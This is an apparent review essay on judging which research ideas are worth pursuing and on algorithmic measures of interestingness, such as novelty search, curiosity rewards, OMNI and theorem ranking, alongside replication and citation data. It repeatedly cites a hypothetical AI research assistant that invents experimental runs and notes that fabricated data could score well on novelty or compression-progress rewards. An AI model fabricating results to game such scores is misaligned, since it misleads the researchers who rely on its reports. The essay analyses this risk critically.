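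A vaguer claim, such as that DNA somehow determines proteins, would have been true but would have given Crick and Brenner nothing to refute. Gamow also offered his scheme as a proposal, which others could test against real sequences. If he had invented sequences to fit it, that test would have misled them. But one famous case cannot show how often false ideas turn out to be useful, because people tend to forget the ones that do not.

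### Estimating the gains and costs

Nobody knew in 1953 what the diamond code would lead to, so a judge needs some way to estimate gains in advance. Duerr and Fischer propose a "virtue-economic" account, which uses the virtues of theories as signs of promise. To decide whether to pursue an idea, a judge asks whether further work is likely to produce a theory that is accurate, explains a lot, connects separate phenomena or leads to new predictions. When deciding whether to accept a theory, the judge looks instead at what it has already achieved.

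The account also includes benefits that do not depend on the idea's success. Work on a false idea may improve a method of measurement or calculation. Toy models, which simplify their subject so heavily that everyone knows they are false, can be worth exploring for similar reasons. The effort needed to develop an idea also matters, and simple and familiar ideas generally take less. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues add that anyone judging an idea should count money, time and equipment as well as mental effort.

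Duerr and Fischer want competent and impartial judges, rather than a formula, to weigh the virtues, and to check that their weights give sensible answers in other cases. Judges can still reasonably disagree. For example, Copernicus's model explained the general pattern of the planets' movements more simply than the older Earth-centred model, but was no simpler to use for exact predictions.

An LLM judge could apply the same list, but someone has to check the evidence first. Otherwise the daylight answer would score well, because it is simple and its invented runs make it look accurate.

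The value of an idea also depends on the experiment that tests it. Fischer (2026), in *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, lists features that can help researchers learn more from an experiment, including a clear signal, precision and sensitivity to many conditions. Simplicity and continuity with existing practice reduce the resources it needs. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, without looking for it, partly because their antenna responded to many kinds of radiation. Similarly, if the laboratory includes some glass tubes when it tests the mould answer, it will learn more if mould is harmless.

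Equipment can also be valuable for questions that nobody has asked yet. The proposed Future Circular Collider would occupy a tunnel about 91 kilometres around, and its plan covers more than 70 years. Critics complain that it has no clear hypothesis to test. In his work on experiments, Fischer replies that judging a facility by one question at a time misses the value of combining many, though he does not claim that this collider is worth building. He takes seriously the worry that such forecasts favour research with predictable results, since discoveries such as X-rays came as a surprise, but argues that people can still plan experiments to make surprises more likely.

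Whether an idea is worth pursuing also depends on who is choosing. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, treat an idea as worth pursuing only for a particular person or group with particular goals. They point out that the most promising project may use up a budget that could have paid for two slightly less promising ones that would achieve more together. A test too risky for one doctoral student may suit a field with hundreds of laboratories.

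### How deep learning changes the calculation

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how machine learning can make an idea more worth pursuing. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues identify three ways, each corresponding to a part of the formula.

- **Plausibility:** A prediction that fits what biochemists already know can raise the probability that pursuing it will succeed.
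- **Fruitfulness:** A predicted shape may suggest how a protein works or what experiment to do next, which increases the gain.
- **Cost:** AlphaFold can predict in seconds what might take weeks or months to establish in a laboratory. Its public database contains more than 214 million predicted structures.

Lower costs alone can change which ideas are worth testing. If the cost of testing the bold idea whose failure would be uninformative fell from 3 to 1, the idea's value would rise from −1 to 1.

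Each of these benefits has a corresponding risk, which Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call an illusion of pursuitworthiness. AlphaFold sometimes predicts a stable shape for a protein region that has none, so a dead end looks plausible. A system that generates ideas may make them look more fertile than they are. Researchers may also choose cheap tests over better ones. For example, a laboratory with 3 units to spend could run three of the cheaper tests, for a total value of 3, or run a test of the bold idea whose failure would be informative, for a value of 4.4.

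AlphaFold can legitimately raise p because researchers have tested its predictions against known structures that it had not seen in training. But Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn that a model can do well on such tests by relying on shortcuts that fail elsewhere, so scientists also need to compare its output with their background knowledge. Neither check would necessarily catch invented runs like those in the daylight answer.

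### Khosrowi's four questions

AlphaFold works on problems that people have chosen, but other systems recommend problems or hypotheses to pursue, or predict which ones scientists will take up. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi asks whether these systems can guide research well and how anyone could tell, what standards they apply, whether they can lead to genuinely new discoveries, and how they can take account of social and moral values.

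An AI system's guidance is hard to judge because its predictions can change what happens. If an economic model predicts that a bank will run short of money, customers may withdraw their savings and cause the shortage. Similarly, if an AI system predicts that scientists will soon study a certain material, some may do so because of the prediction. The system then looks accurate even if the material was not worth studying.

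A system that predicts how interesting people will find an idea could help make its own predictions come true. Khosrowi describes SciMuse, for which Gu and Krenn asked more than 100 research leaders to rate about 4,400 machine-generated ideas for interest. Nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Gu and Krenn then trained models to predict such ratings, and suggested that funding agencies might find methods like theirs useful. If agencies used them, a high predicted rating could bring an idea money and attention.

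An AI system's recommendations might speed up good research that people would have done anyway, lead them to good research they would have missed, or discourage bad projects. They could also draw people into bad projects or crowd out good ones. The accuracy of the system's predictions after its release does not show which of these effects it had. Tests on past papers avoid this problem because the system could not have influenced those papers, but they show only that it can anticipate what scientists do.

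A defender can answer that recommendations change which experiments people run, not how the experiments turn out. Whether a recommended drug kills cancer cells in a dish, for example, doesn't depend on the recommendation. Developers should therefore count confirmed results instead of how many people followed the advice. This is a good answer, but it leaves open what the same people would have discovered without the system. To find out, researchers could give recommendations to a randomly chosen group of laboratories and compare their discoveries with those of the other laboratories. Khosrowi calls for experiments on this question and for simulations of how scientists would respond.

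The standards behind a recommendation are often unclear. Whether scientists connect two ideas depends partly on funding, fashion and who knows whom, so a system that predicts the connection also learns about these influences. Khosrowi warns against concluding that research is worth doing because it is likely to happen. Research is also not worth doing just because nobody would otherwise do it, which is a problem for systems that look for ideas scientists would miss.

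Developers can publish what their systems optimise and test how the recommendations change when that target changes. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, propose turning aims such as surprise, interest and novelty into explicit objectives that a computer can calculate. That would make the standards easier to criticise, but it would not show that they are right, because the formula for the value of pursuit does not include interest. A high interest score is useful only if it helps to predict the gains, the costs or p.

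Khosrowi's doubts about novelty are the weakest of the four concerns. One example is A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose developers reported 41 new compounds in 2023, after which other researchers questioned whether any of them were new. Another is a 2009 program that was reported to find laws of physics without prior knowledge, though critics argued that such knowledge had been built into it. These cases are reasons to check claims of novelty carefully, but we can learn little from them about what current systems can do.

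The obvious defence on values is that people should set the goals and let machines find the best way to reach them. Google's AI co-scientist, for example, lets users describe a research goal in detail. Khosrowi answers that goals often change during research, that an AI's target may contain values nobody has noticed, and that scientists in a hurry may follow the system's advice without considering either problem. Regular reviews would help with changing goals, though they take up some of the time the system saves.

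A defender might also say that human scientists follow fashion and favour well-funded topics. Khosrowi replies that automation can spread one system's bias across a whole field. He also thinks such faults are often easier, in principle, to correct in a machine than in people. This gives developers a reason to look for them before laboratories rely on the recommendations.

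## How do open-ended search algorithms measure what is interesting?

Computer scientists were developing ways for machines to calculate interest and novelty long before Krenn and Champion proposed it for science. Much of this work belongs to research on open-endedness, a system's ability to produce new and interesting things without end. The usual model is biological evolution, which has no target but keeps producing new forms of life. A program meant to do the same needs some score for choosing which of its products to build on.

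### Why researchers gave up fixed objectives

Most search programs have an objective, a function that scores each candidate by how close it comes to a goal. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, keeps a population of candidate designs, copies the best-scoring ones with small random changes, and repeats. This works well if each step towards the goal raises the score, but the route to the goal often passes through candidates that score worse. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push their fingers further in, and a search that scored progress towards freedom would reject that move.

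Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive. A search that follows it discards the stepping stones, which are intermediate designs that lead to the goal without resembling it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious the goal, the less useful the score is for choosing a direction. Gamow's diamond code was one such stepping stone. It would probably have scored low on closeness to the real genetic code, but it prompted Crick and Brenner to work on the problem.

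### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, leaves the goal out of the score altogether. It works as follows.

1. The program runs each candidate and records its behaviour in a form that the researchers have chosen, such as the place where a robot stops.
2. It finds the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours that were highly novel at the time.
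3. The candidate's score is its average distance from those neighbours, ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where x is the candidate's behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the behaviour enters the archive.
5. The program copies and varies the candidates with the highest scores.

If *k* is 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3 scores 2, while a robot whose nearest neighbours are at distances 10, 12 and 14 scores 12, even if it stopped much further from the exit.

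Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit, and the program evolved the small neural network that steered it. In the version with an objective, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the exit. The hard maze had dead ends that led towards the exit, so robots that got stuck in them scored well. To do better, a robot had to go through areas with much lower scores. Lehman and Stanley also tried selecting networks at random, and repeated the comparison with a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk.

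| Task | Rewarded for the objective | Rewarded for novelty | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls, runs solved | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |
| Walking, average distance in 15 seconds | 2.88 metres | 4.04 metres | Not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the exit was no better than choosing at random. But novelty search also failed when two outer walls were removed. Robots could then wander into the empty space outside, where every new stopping place counted as novel but didn't help them learn the maze. The walls had helped novelty search by making it hard for robots to stop somewhere new without learning to navigate.

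The results also depend on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only a robot's distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places could be recorded as the same. They do not claim that novelty is a better guide than objectives in general. Novelty search does not tend to refine a solution once it finds one, and it can keep rewarding robots for stopping at slightly different points, which few people would find interesting. Lehman and Stanley suggest requiring every candidate to meet some minimum standard before its novelty counts.

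### The noisy-television problem

Other researchers built curiosity into reinforcement learning by rewarding surprise. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its error. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a system of this kind from 1990. This reward is sensible because errors are often largest where the agent has most to learn.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) trained curiosity-driven agents on 48 Atari video games without rewarding them for points. One version of the agent still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the games. The researchers suggest that this is partly because game designers lay out their games so that exploring leads to progress.

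Rewarding an agent for surprise is a problem when something is permanently unpredictable. Suppose a television jumps to one of eight channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even an agent that knows exactly how the television works cannot predict the next channel, so every press gives it log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise. A corridor that it has learned to predict perfectly gives 0 bits. The agent therefore earns the most reward by staying at the television and pressing the button.

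Burda and colleagues built this television into a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward in the last room. Without the television, agents rewarded only for reaching that room never found it, while agents also rewarded for curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the television drastically slowed the curious agents' progress, although some eventually learned the route.

A novelty score based on distance has the same weakness. If Lehman and Stanley had recorded the picture on a television screen as part of a robot's behaviour, random pictures would have kept earning high scores. They avoided this by recording only positions. A program that strings technical terms together at random would cause the same problem for written ideas, because almost every sentence it produces is new but readers learn nothing from them.

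### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward from the size of the agent's prediction errors to the improvement in its predictions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes rewarding errors that shrink over time as the first proposed solution to the noisy TV problem. The agent then gets no reward for watching the television, because watching it never improves the agent's predictions of it.

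Schmidhuber later expressed the idea in terms of compression, which means describing the same data in fewer bits. A regularity in the data makes this possible. If B(D, O(t)) measures how compactly an observer O can describe data D at time t, the interestingness of the data is the rate at which B rises:

I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

In practice, a program can count the bits it saves by learning. The following figures are invented, and each row describes a string of 1,000 binary digits.

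| Data | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros, which the observer already expects | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A repeating pattern that the observer has just noticed | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Total darkness and white noise are therefore equally boring, because the observer has already learned everything about the darkness and the noise has no pattern to learn. The repeating pattern will be boring too once the observer knows it. Interest also depends on the observer's abilities. The digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often digits occur, but a short program can generate them all. For Schmidhuber, a scientific discovery is an unusually large reduction in description length. Newton's law of gravity shortened the description of a huge number of observations, and Einstein's theory shortened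 it further by explaining where Newton's predictions were slightly wrong.

A 1995 version rewarded an agent for how much new evidence changed its probabilities. Researchers later named this quantity Bayesian surprise, and the research system AutoDiscovery uses it to choose hypotheses.

A version from 1997 comes closer to the way science works. Two programs propose small computational experiments and bet on the results. If one accepts the other's bet, the system runs the experiment and the winner takes the loser's stake. A program can gain only by being right about something its opponent gets wrong, so the scheme rewards surprising predictions only when they come true.

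*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) discusses a practical drawback of rewarding progress. A system can measure progress only after doing the work, but it needs to predict beforehand which work will produce progress. Training a second model to make this prediction is difficult because material stops being instructive once the system has learned it, each training example may require a full training run, and it is hard to tell which item in a large batch caused an improvement.

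Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under certain assumptions about how data arise, a system's chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since its last one. Experiments with three simple kinds of computing system agreed with the theory. The result concerns strings of digits, though, and a field of science can recover from a long standstill, as general relativity did after about thirty years.

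### Novelty plus learnability

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define a system as open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. They quote the researcher Lisa Soros, who said that observers of such a system will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's product number T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for the average over any randomness. The two conditions are:

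- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the earlier products always makes a later one easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a laboratory that publishes a series of papers and a research student elsewhere who reads them. A student who knows only Newton's physics will find Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still. But each paper the student reads helps with the next. With invented numbers, the student's prediction errors might look like this:

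| Papers read so far | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 | Error on paper 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The papers are novel because the errors rise from left to right, and learnable because the errors fall from top to bottom. Under the strict definition, both patterns must continue forever, but Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended over a limited period.

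The definition excludes two kinds of noisy television. If the screen always shows the same kind of random noise, the observer gradually learns how often each picture appears, and after that the pictures don't get any harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to a different, arbitrary kind of noise, there is always something new, but earlier pictures don't help the observer predict later ones.

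Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer, who must find its output both novel and learnable. A series of aircraft designs meets both conditions for a student of aerospace engineering. A mouse would find the designs novel but couldn't learn from them, while a superintelligent alien could learn from them but would find nothing new. The observer's choice of error measure determines what counts as interesting. For example, a research student reading a laboratory's papers can choose a measure that ignores their font and focuses on their methods, but must choose it without knowing the laboratory's work in advance. Otherwise, the student could disregard the papers and find something of their own invention interesting.

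Neither condition requires the results to be true. Suppose the laboratory does no experiments and invents all its results from a consistent but false theory, making bolder claims every year. A student who has read the earlier papers will predict the later ones better, and there will always be a more surprising paper to come, so the laboratory meets the definition. Hughes and colleagues do argue that a superhuman AI would have to create and refute explanations using "a source of evidence", but their definition of open-endedness does not include this requirement.

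### OMNI: asking a language model

Selecting for learnability still leaves far too many tasks to choose from. A household robot could spend years learning slightly different ways to lay out cutlery and make measurable progress on each. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that every simple formula for interestingness has such loopholes. They propose asking a language model which tasks are interesting, because its training text includes much of what people have written about what interests and bores them. Woolley and Stanley had earlier combined novelty search with the choices of a person, who picked interesting behaviours from a screen.

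OMNI trains an agent on many tasks and uses two filters to decide which to practise. One measures learning progress as the difference between the agent's recent success rate on a task and a slower-moving average. The other is a language model that is given the tasks the agent can already do and labels each remaining task interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001. If one interesting task and nine boring ones show equal progress, this raises the interesting task's share of training from 10 to about 99 per cent.

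The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting more of the same item, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | Average success on interesting tasks |
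|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the language model | 14 | 82 | 78% |

The filter helped even with the boring tasks, probably because many of them were easy for an agent that had mastered the interesting ones. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the agent learned 1 task with random choice, 4 with learning progress and 8 with OMNI. In AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks, such as slicing a potato with a knife, and wrote the conditions that the simulator checked to decide whether the agent had succeeded. The agent again learned more tasks with OMNI than with the alternatives.

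These experiments show that a language model can recognise repetition. In Crafter, however, the researchers had decided which tasks counted as boring, and created them by changing numbers, combining tasks or rewording them. It is much easier to recognise that "collect seven pieces of wood" adds little to "collect wood" than to recognise which of two unfamiliar research ideas will be fruitful.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but question how far it will generalise. An AI system would not necessarily learn most from the same things as a person, and human intuition may be a poor guide in unexplored areas. Better language models would not necessarily solve this, because they would still be learning from what people have found interesting so far.

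### What mathematicians single out

Whether a language model's idea of what is interesting matches that of experts is a question researchers can test. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, did so for mathematics, mainly using Mathlib, a large library of theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Instead of asking mathematicians for ratings, Gangloff looked at which theorems they had already singled out, and used three labels:

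- **Marked:** the people who wrote a file listed the theorem among its main results. This applies to 3,205 theorems.
- **Listed:** the theorem is on one of four curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems.
- **Named:** the library's notes call the theorem by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. This applies to 1,684 theorems.

Gangloff then measured features of each theorem that are available as soon as it is proved, including the length of the statement, the size of the proof, how many layers of earlier results it rests on, and the range of subfields the proof draws on. A statistical model learned how much weight to give each feature. For comparison, an LLM judge rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem.

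The scores below are the probabilities that a method ranks a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same subfield. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Method | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the tower of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later theorems use it | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
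| All features available at the time of proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| LLM judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All those features plus the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

This table's comparison is slightly unfair to the judge, because the features draw on the proof and the judge had only the statement. When Gangloff gave the judge the proof as well, it matched the features on marked and named theorems and scored 0.045 higher on listed ones. Gangloff attributes that lead to the judge's information about which results people teach and survey. The judge was a 2024 model, so a current one might do better.

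No single measure did as well as the combination. Proof length alone, for example, is unreliable, because a routine calculation can need a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. *Cube Query Interestingness* (Gkitsakis, Kaloudis and colleagues, 2023) studied what makes a database query interesting to its user and similarly found that none of novelty, relevance, surprise and peculiarity dominated. Surprise mattered less and novelty more as a session went on.

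Gangloff also asked how much the three groups of people value the same things. One set of weights, shared by all three, kept 91 per cent of the predictive signal for marked theorems, 99 per cent for listed ones and 98 per cent for named ones. For marked theorems, the shared weights scored 0.758 and the group's own weights 0.783, where chance is 0.5, so the share kept is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.91. The groups mostly picked different theorems, since for any two labels, only 3 to 10 per cent of the theorems with at least one of them had both. But the theorems they picked had similar qualities, especially short statements with long proofs that rest on many earlier results from several subfields.

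Tastes did not differ detectably between subfields such as algebra and probability, though they did between individual authors. For theorems, later use did not improve predictions of which ones people singled out. For definitions, later use was a better predictor than anything visible at the start (0.677 against 0.609). A definition's value, like a theory's fertility, seems to show mainly in what people do with it.

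The method worked less well elsewhere. In 20,144 ordinary mathematics papers, features of the statement alone scored 0.529 at identifying the results that authors mention in their introductions, which is barely better than guessing. The judge scored 0.669. When Gangloff mixed real theorems with dull variants and removed clues from the surrounding text, the features put the real theorem first in 33 per cent of groups, against 21 per cent for a random choice. An assistant that proposes many versions of one idea would need to make this kind of choice.

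Every theorem in the study was already proved. A computer had checked every proof in Mathlib, and the papers presented their results as proved. The scores therefore measure how well a method finds interesting theorems among true ones, not how it would rank an attractive false statement.

### From simulators to written hypotheses

Most of these methods can leave truth out of the score because something else takes care of it.

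| Method | What the score measures | What establishes that the result is real |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Distance from earlier behaviours | The simulator records where the robot stopped |
| Compression progress | Bits saved by learning | The data come from the agent's own observations |
| Novelty plus learnability | Changes in an observer's prediction errors | Nothing in the definition |
| OMNI | Learning progress and a language model's view of what interests people | The game or simulator checks whether the agent completed the task |
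| Gangloff's features | Resemblance to theorems that people singled out | A computer checks the proof |

A robot in the maze has to reach a corner to score for it, but a research assistant that submits text can raise its score by describing a result it never obtained, as it does in the daylight answer. Adding learnability to a novelty score does not prevent this, because a false claim can be perfectly learnable. For example, "Each extra hour of daylight destroys 3 per cent of the enzyme" is simple, regular and easy to apply to new cases.

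Invented data could even score higher than real data on a measure of compression progress. Real measurements of enzyme activity contain noise that no theory can compress, but the assistant can make its twelve imaginary runs follow a neat pattern that a learner would soon discover and be rewarded for. Schmidhuber calls the stored record of observations "holy" because everything an agent can know about the world depends on it. The reward depends on that record containing only real observations, which is no longer guaranteed when the assistant can add made-up results.

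Gangloff's weights would have a similar problem outside mathematics. They favour a short claim with a long, elaborate proof. In Lean, a computer checks the proof and rejects it if it does not work. The nearest equivalent in a laboratory report is a striking claim with a long account of experiments, and a language model can write that account without doing any of the experiments.

Written hypotheses also have no natural limit, like the maze without its outer walls. After proposing mould spores, an assistant can propose pollen, dust mites, cleaning fumes and so on indefinitely. Each idea is new, but the series may not teach anyone more about the enzyme. Experiments can limit the search as walls would, by ruling out some of these ideas. The assistant must then find others that fit the results.

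One remedy is to calculate novelty or progress only from the laboratory's own logs, provided the assistant cannot alter them. But the score is available only after the experiment, too late to help choose which idea to test.

A reliable log also shows only what happened, not why. If the laboratory really did compare shaded and unshaded samples, the shaded ones might well have kept more activity because they stayed cooler. The result would be genuine, but the claim that daylight breaks down the enzyme would still be false.

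## What happened when human science rewarded surprising results?

Human scientists have worked for decades under a reward much like the one AI research assistants now face. Journals prefer striking results, and universities count citations when deciding whom to promote. Editors and reviewers, like an LLM judge, usually judge a written account without watching the experiment. Human science is therefore an earlier test of rewarding interestingness, and researchers have since repeated hundreds of the published studies to see which results hold up.

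### Davis's recipe

The sociologist Murray Davis, in *That's Interesting!* (1971), argued that theorists become famous for being interesting rather than right, and that a theory's truth "has very little to do with its impact". After examining many well-known social theories, he concluded that each one denied something its audience took for granted, following the pattern "What seems to be X is in reality non-X". Émile Durkheim, for example, argued that suicide, which looks like an individual act, is a product of society. When a theory only confirms what people believe, they reply "That's obvious". When it makes no difference to what they do, they reply "Who cares?"

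How interesting a claim is depends on what its audience already believes. Vilfredo Pareto traced social behaviour to psychological roots before Sigmund Freud did, but his work reached America later. By then Freud had accustomed Americans to such explanations, and Pareto's work attracted much less interest.

Davis chose theories that were already widely known and looked for what they had in common. He did not check how many forgotten theories also denied a common assumption, so his essay cannot show that denying one makes a theory famous. But a research assistant could use the pattern he describes to produce claims without any evidence, by finding a common belief and asserting the opposite. If the audience's beliefs are mostly right, most of those claims will be false.

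### Why surprising results are more often false

Testing removes many false claims, but some survive by chance. How many survive depends on two properties of the test. Its power is the probability that it gives a positive result when the idea is true, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it gives one when the idea is false. Then

share of positive results that are true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

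where the prior is the share of tested ideas that are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, then repeat every test that gave a positive result.

| Tested ideas that are true | True positives | False positives | Positive results that are true | Positive results that a repeat confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% | 76% |
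| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 53% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 23% |

The tests are equally good in every row. Surprising results are less reliable only because the ideas being tested are less likely to be true, so more false ones can pass by luck. A journal that prefers surprising results is choosing from the lower rows.

More evidence can make up for a low prior. The laboratory's biochemist gave the tube explanation a prior of 2 per cent. One positive result from a test like this would raise that to 25 per cent, and a second, independent one would raise it to 84 per cent. Careless analysis weakens the evidence. If researchers try several analyses and report whichever gives a positive result, the false-positive rate might rise to 20 per cent, and only 31 per cent of the positive results in the middle row would be true.

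Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, criticise this kind of calculation, which John Ioannidis made famous in 2005. They point out that few effects are exactly zero, and that real studies do not divide neatly into two groups, one with a 5 per cent chance of a positive result and the other with an 80 per cent chance. They analysed about 180,000 studies from medicine, economics, psychology and other fields. After adjusting for publication bias, they found that statistically significant results usually show the correct direction of the effect, even though an exact repeat of the study would often not be significant.

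This is a good reason not to call every unreplicated finding false, since many may be real effects that the original study exaggerated. It is a weaker reason to believe the surprising findings, because what is true of most of a field's significant results may not be true of the few that its researchers least expected.

### Citations and failed replications

*Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the originals, 97 per cent had reported significant results, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did. A larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested claims from 164 papers and confirmed about 49 per cent, after weighting for papers with several claims. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. Many researchers blame low replication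 rates on a culture that rewards novel and "interesting" findings, but there are other possible causes, such as small samples.

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) looked directly for a link between how much interest a paper attracts and whether it replicates. They took 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the half that had failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations per paper than the half that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

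Experts had also bet beforehand on which of the 80 findings would replicate. Their bets predicted the results well, and the papers they doubted were also cited more. So people in the field could often recognise a doubtful result, yet reviewers had let these papers through. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to more interesting results, but they could not test this because they had no data on rejected papers.

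Carol Ting objects in a 2024 blog post, also titled *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, that the paper's analysis seems to treat every failed replication as a false positive. The calculation above supports her objection. In the top row of the table, about 104 of the 425 positive results would fail to replicate if the study were repeated, and the idea tested would be true in 77 per cent of those failures. The citation gap is therefore evidence about which findings replicate, and only indirect evidence about which are true.

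The gap also varies by field. It was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that in the psychology project alone it is small and not significant. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* likewise found that citations in psychology do not predict replicability. In systems biology, by contrast, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* estimates that reproducible models received about 30 per cent more citations between 2013 and 2020, although reproducing a model is a different test from repeating an experiment on people. These results give little reason to use citations as a sign of reliability, but they don't establish that unreliable work generally attracts more of them.

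Researchers also disagree about whether a failed replication reduces a paper's influence. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in citations, and only 12 per cent of later citations acknowledged the failure. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) found that citation patterns changed little after 95 replications. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) estimated that citations fell by 5 to 9 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

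Papers that fail to replicate are hard to compare with papers that succeed because, as Coupé and Reed note in *Do Replications Make a Difference?*, their citation trends already differ before the replication. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) avoided that comparison by following 228 papers that all failed and comparing each one's citations with its own earlier trend. Citations were 20.8 a year, 14 per cent below the predicted 24.1, and the gap grew with time. Other criticism of the same papers may have caused some of the decline. Even on this estimate, a paper keeps 86 per cent of its expected citations after failing to replicate, so a reward based on citations would shrink very little.

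### Surprise and impact

The case for rewarding surprise is that it also goes with influential work. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, studied nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They described each paper by its contents, meaning its subject keywords, and by its contexts, meaning the journals it cites. A model trained on earlier years then estimated how often each combination should appear:

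expected frequency = closeness of the items × popularity of the items

The model calculates how close two keywords are by multiplying their strengths in each topic and adding the products. Suppose "enzyme storage" and "protein stability" each belong 0.9 to biochemistry and 0.1 to materials science, while "plastic leaching" belongs 0.1 to biochemistry and 0.9 to materials science. Enzyme storage then has a closeness of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 to protein stability and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 to plastic leaching. If all three keywords are equally popular, the model predicts that the first pair will appear together about 4.6 times as often as the second. The lower the predicted frequency of a paper's combination of keywords, the higher its surprise score.

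Shi and Evans defined a hit as a paper among the 10 per cent most cited of its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as random papers to be hits, and those with the most surprising mix of journals were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were highly surprising in both ways were hits. These hits typically came from a team in one field that solved a problem for readers in a distant one.

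Prizes followed a different pattern. Nobel-winning papers had unusual keywords but a more conventional mix of journals than average, perhaps because prize committees belong to particular disciplines. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), an analysis of 17.9 million papers, found that the most highly cited papers rely mainly on very conventional combinations, with a few unusual ones added.

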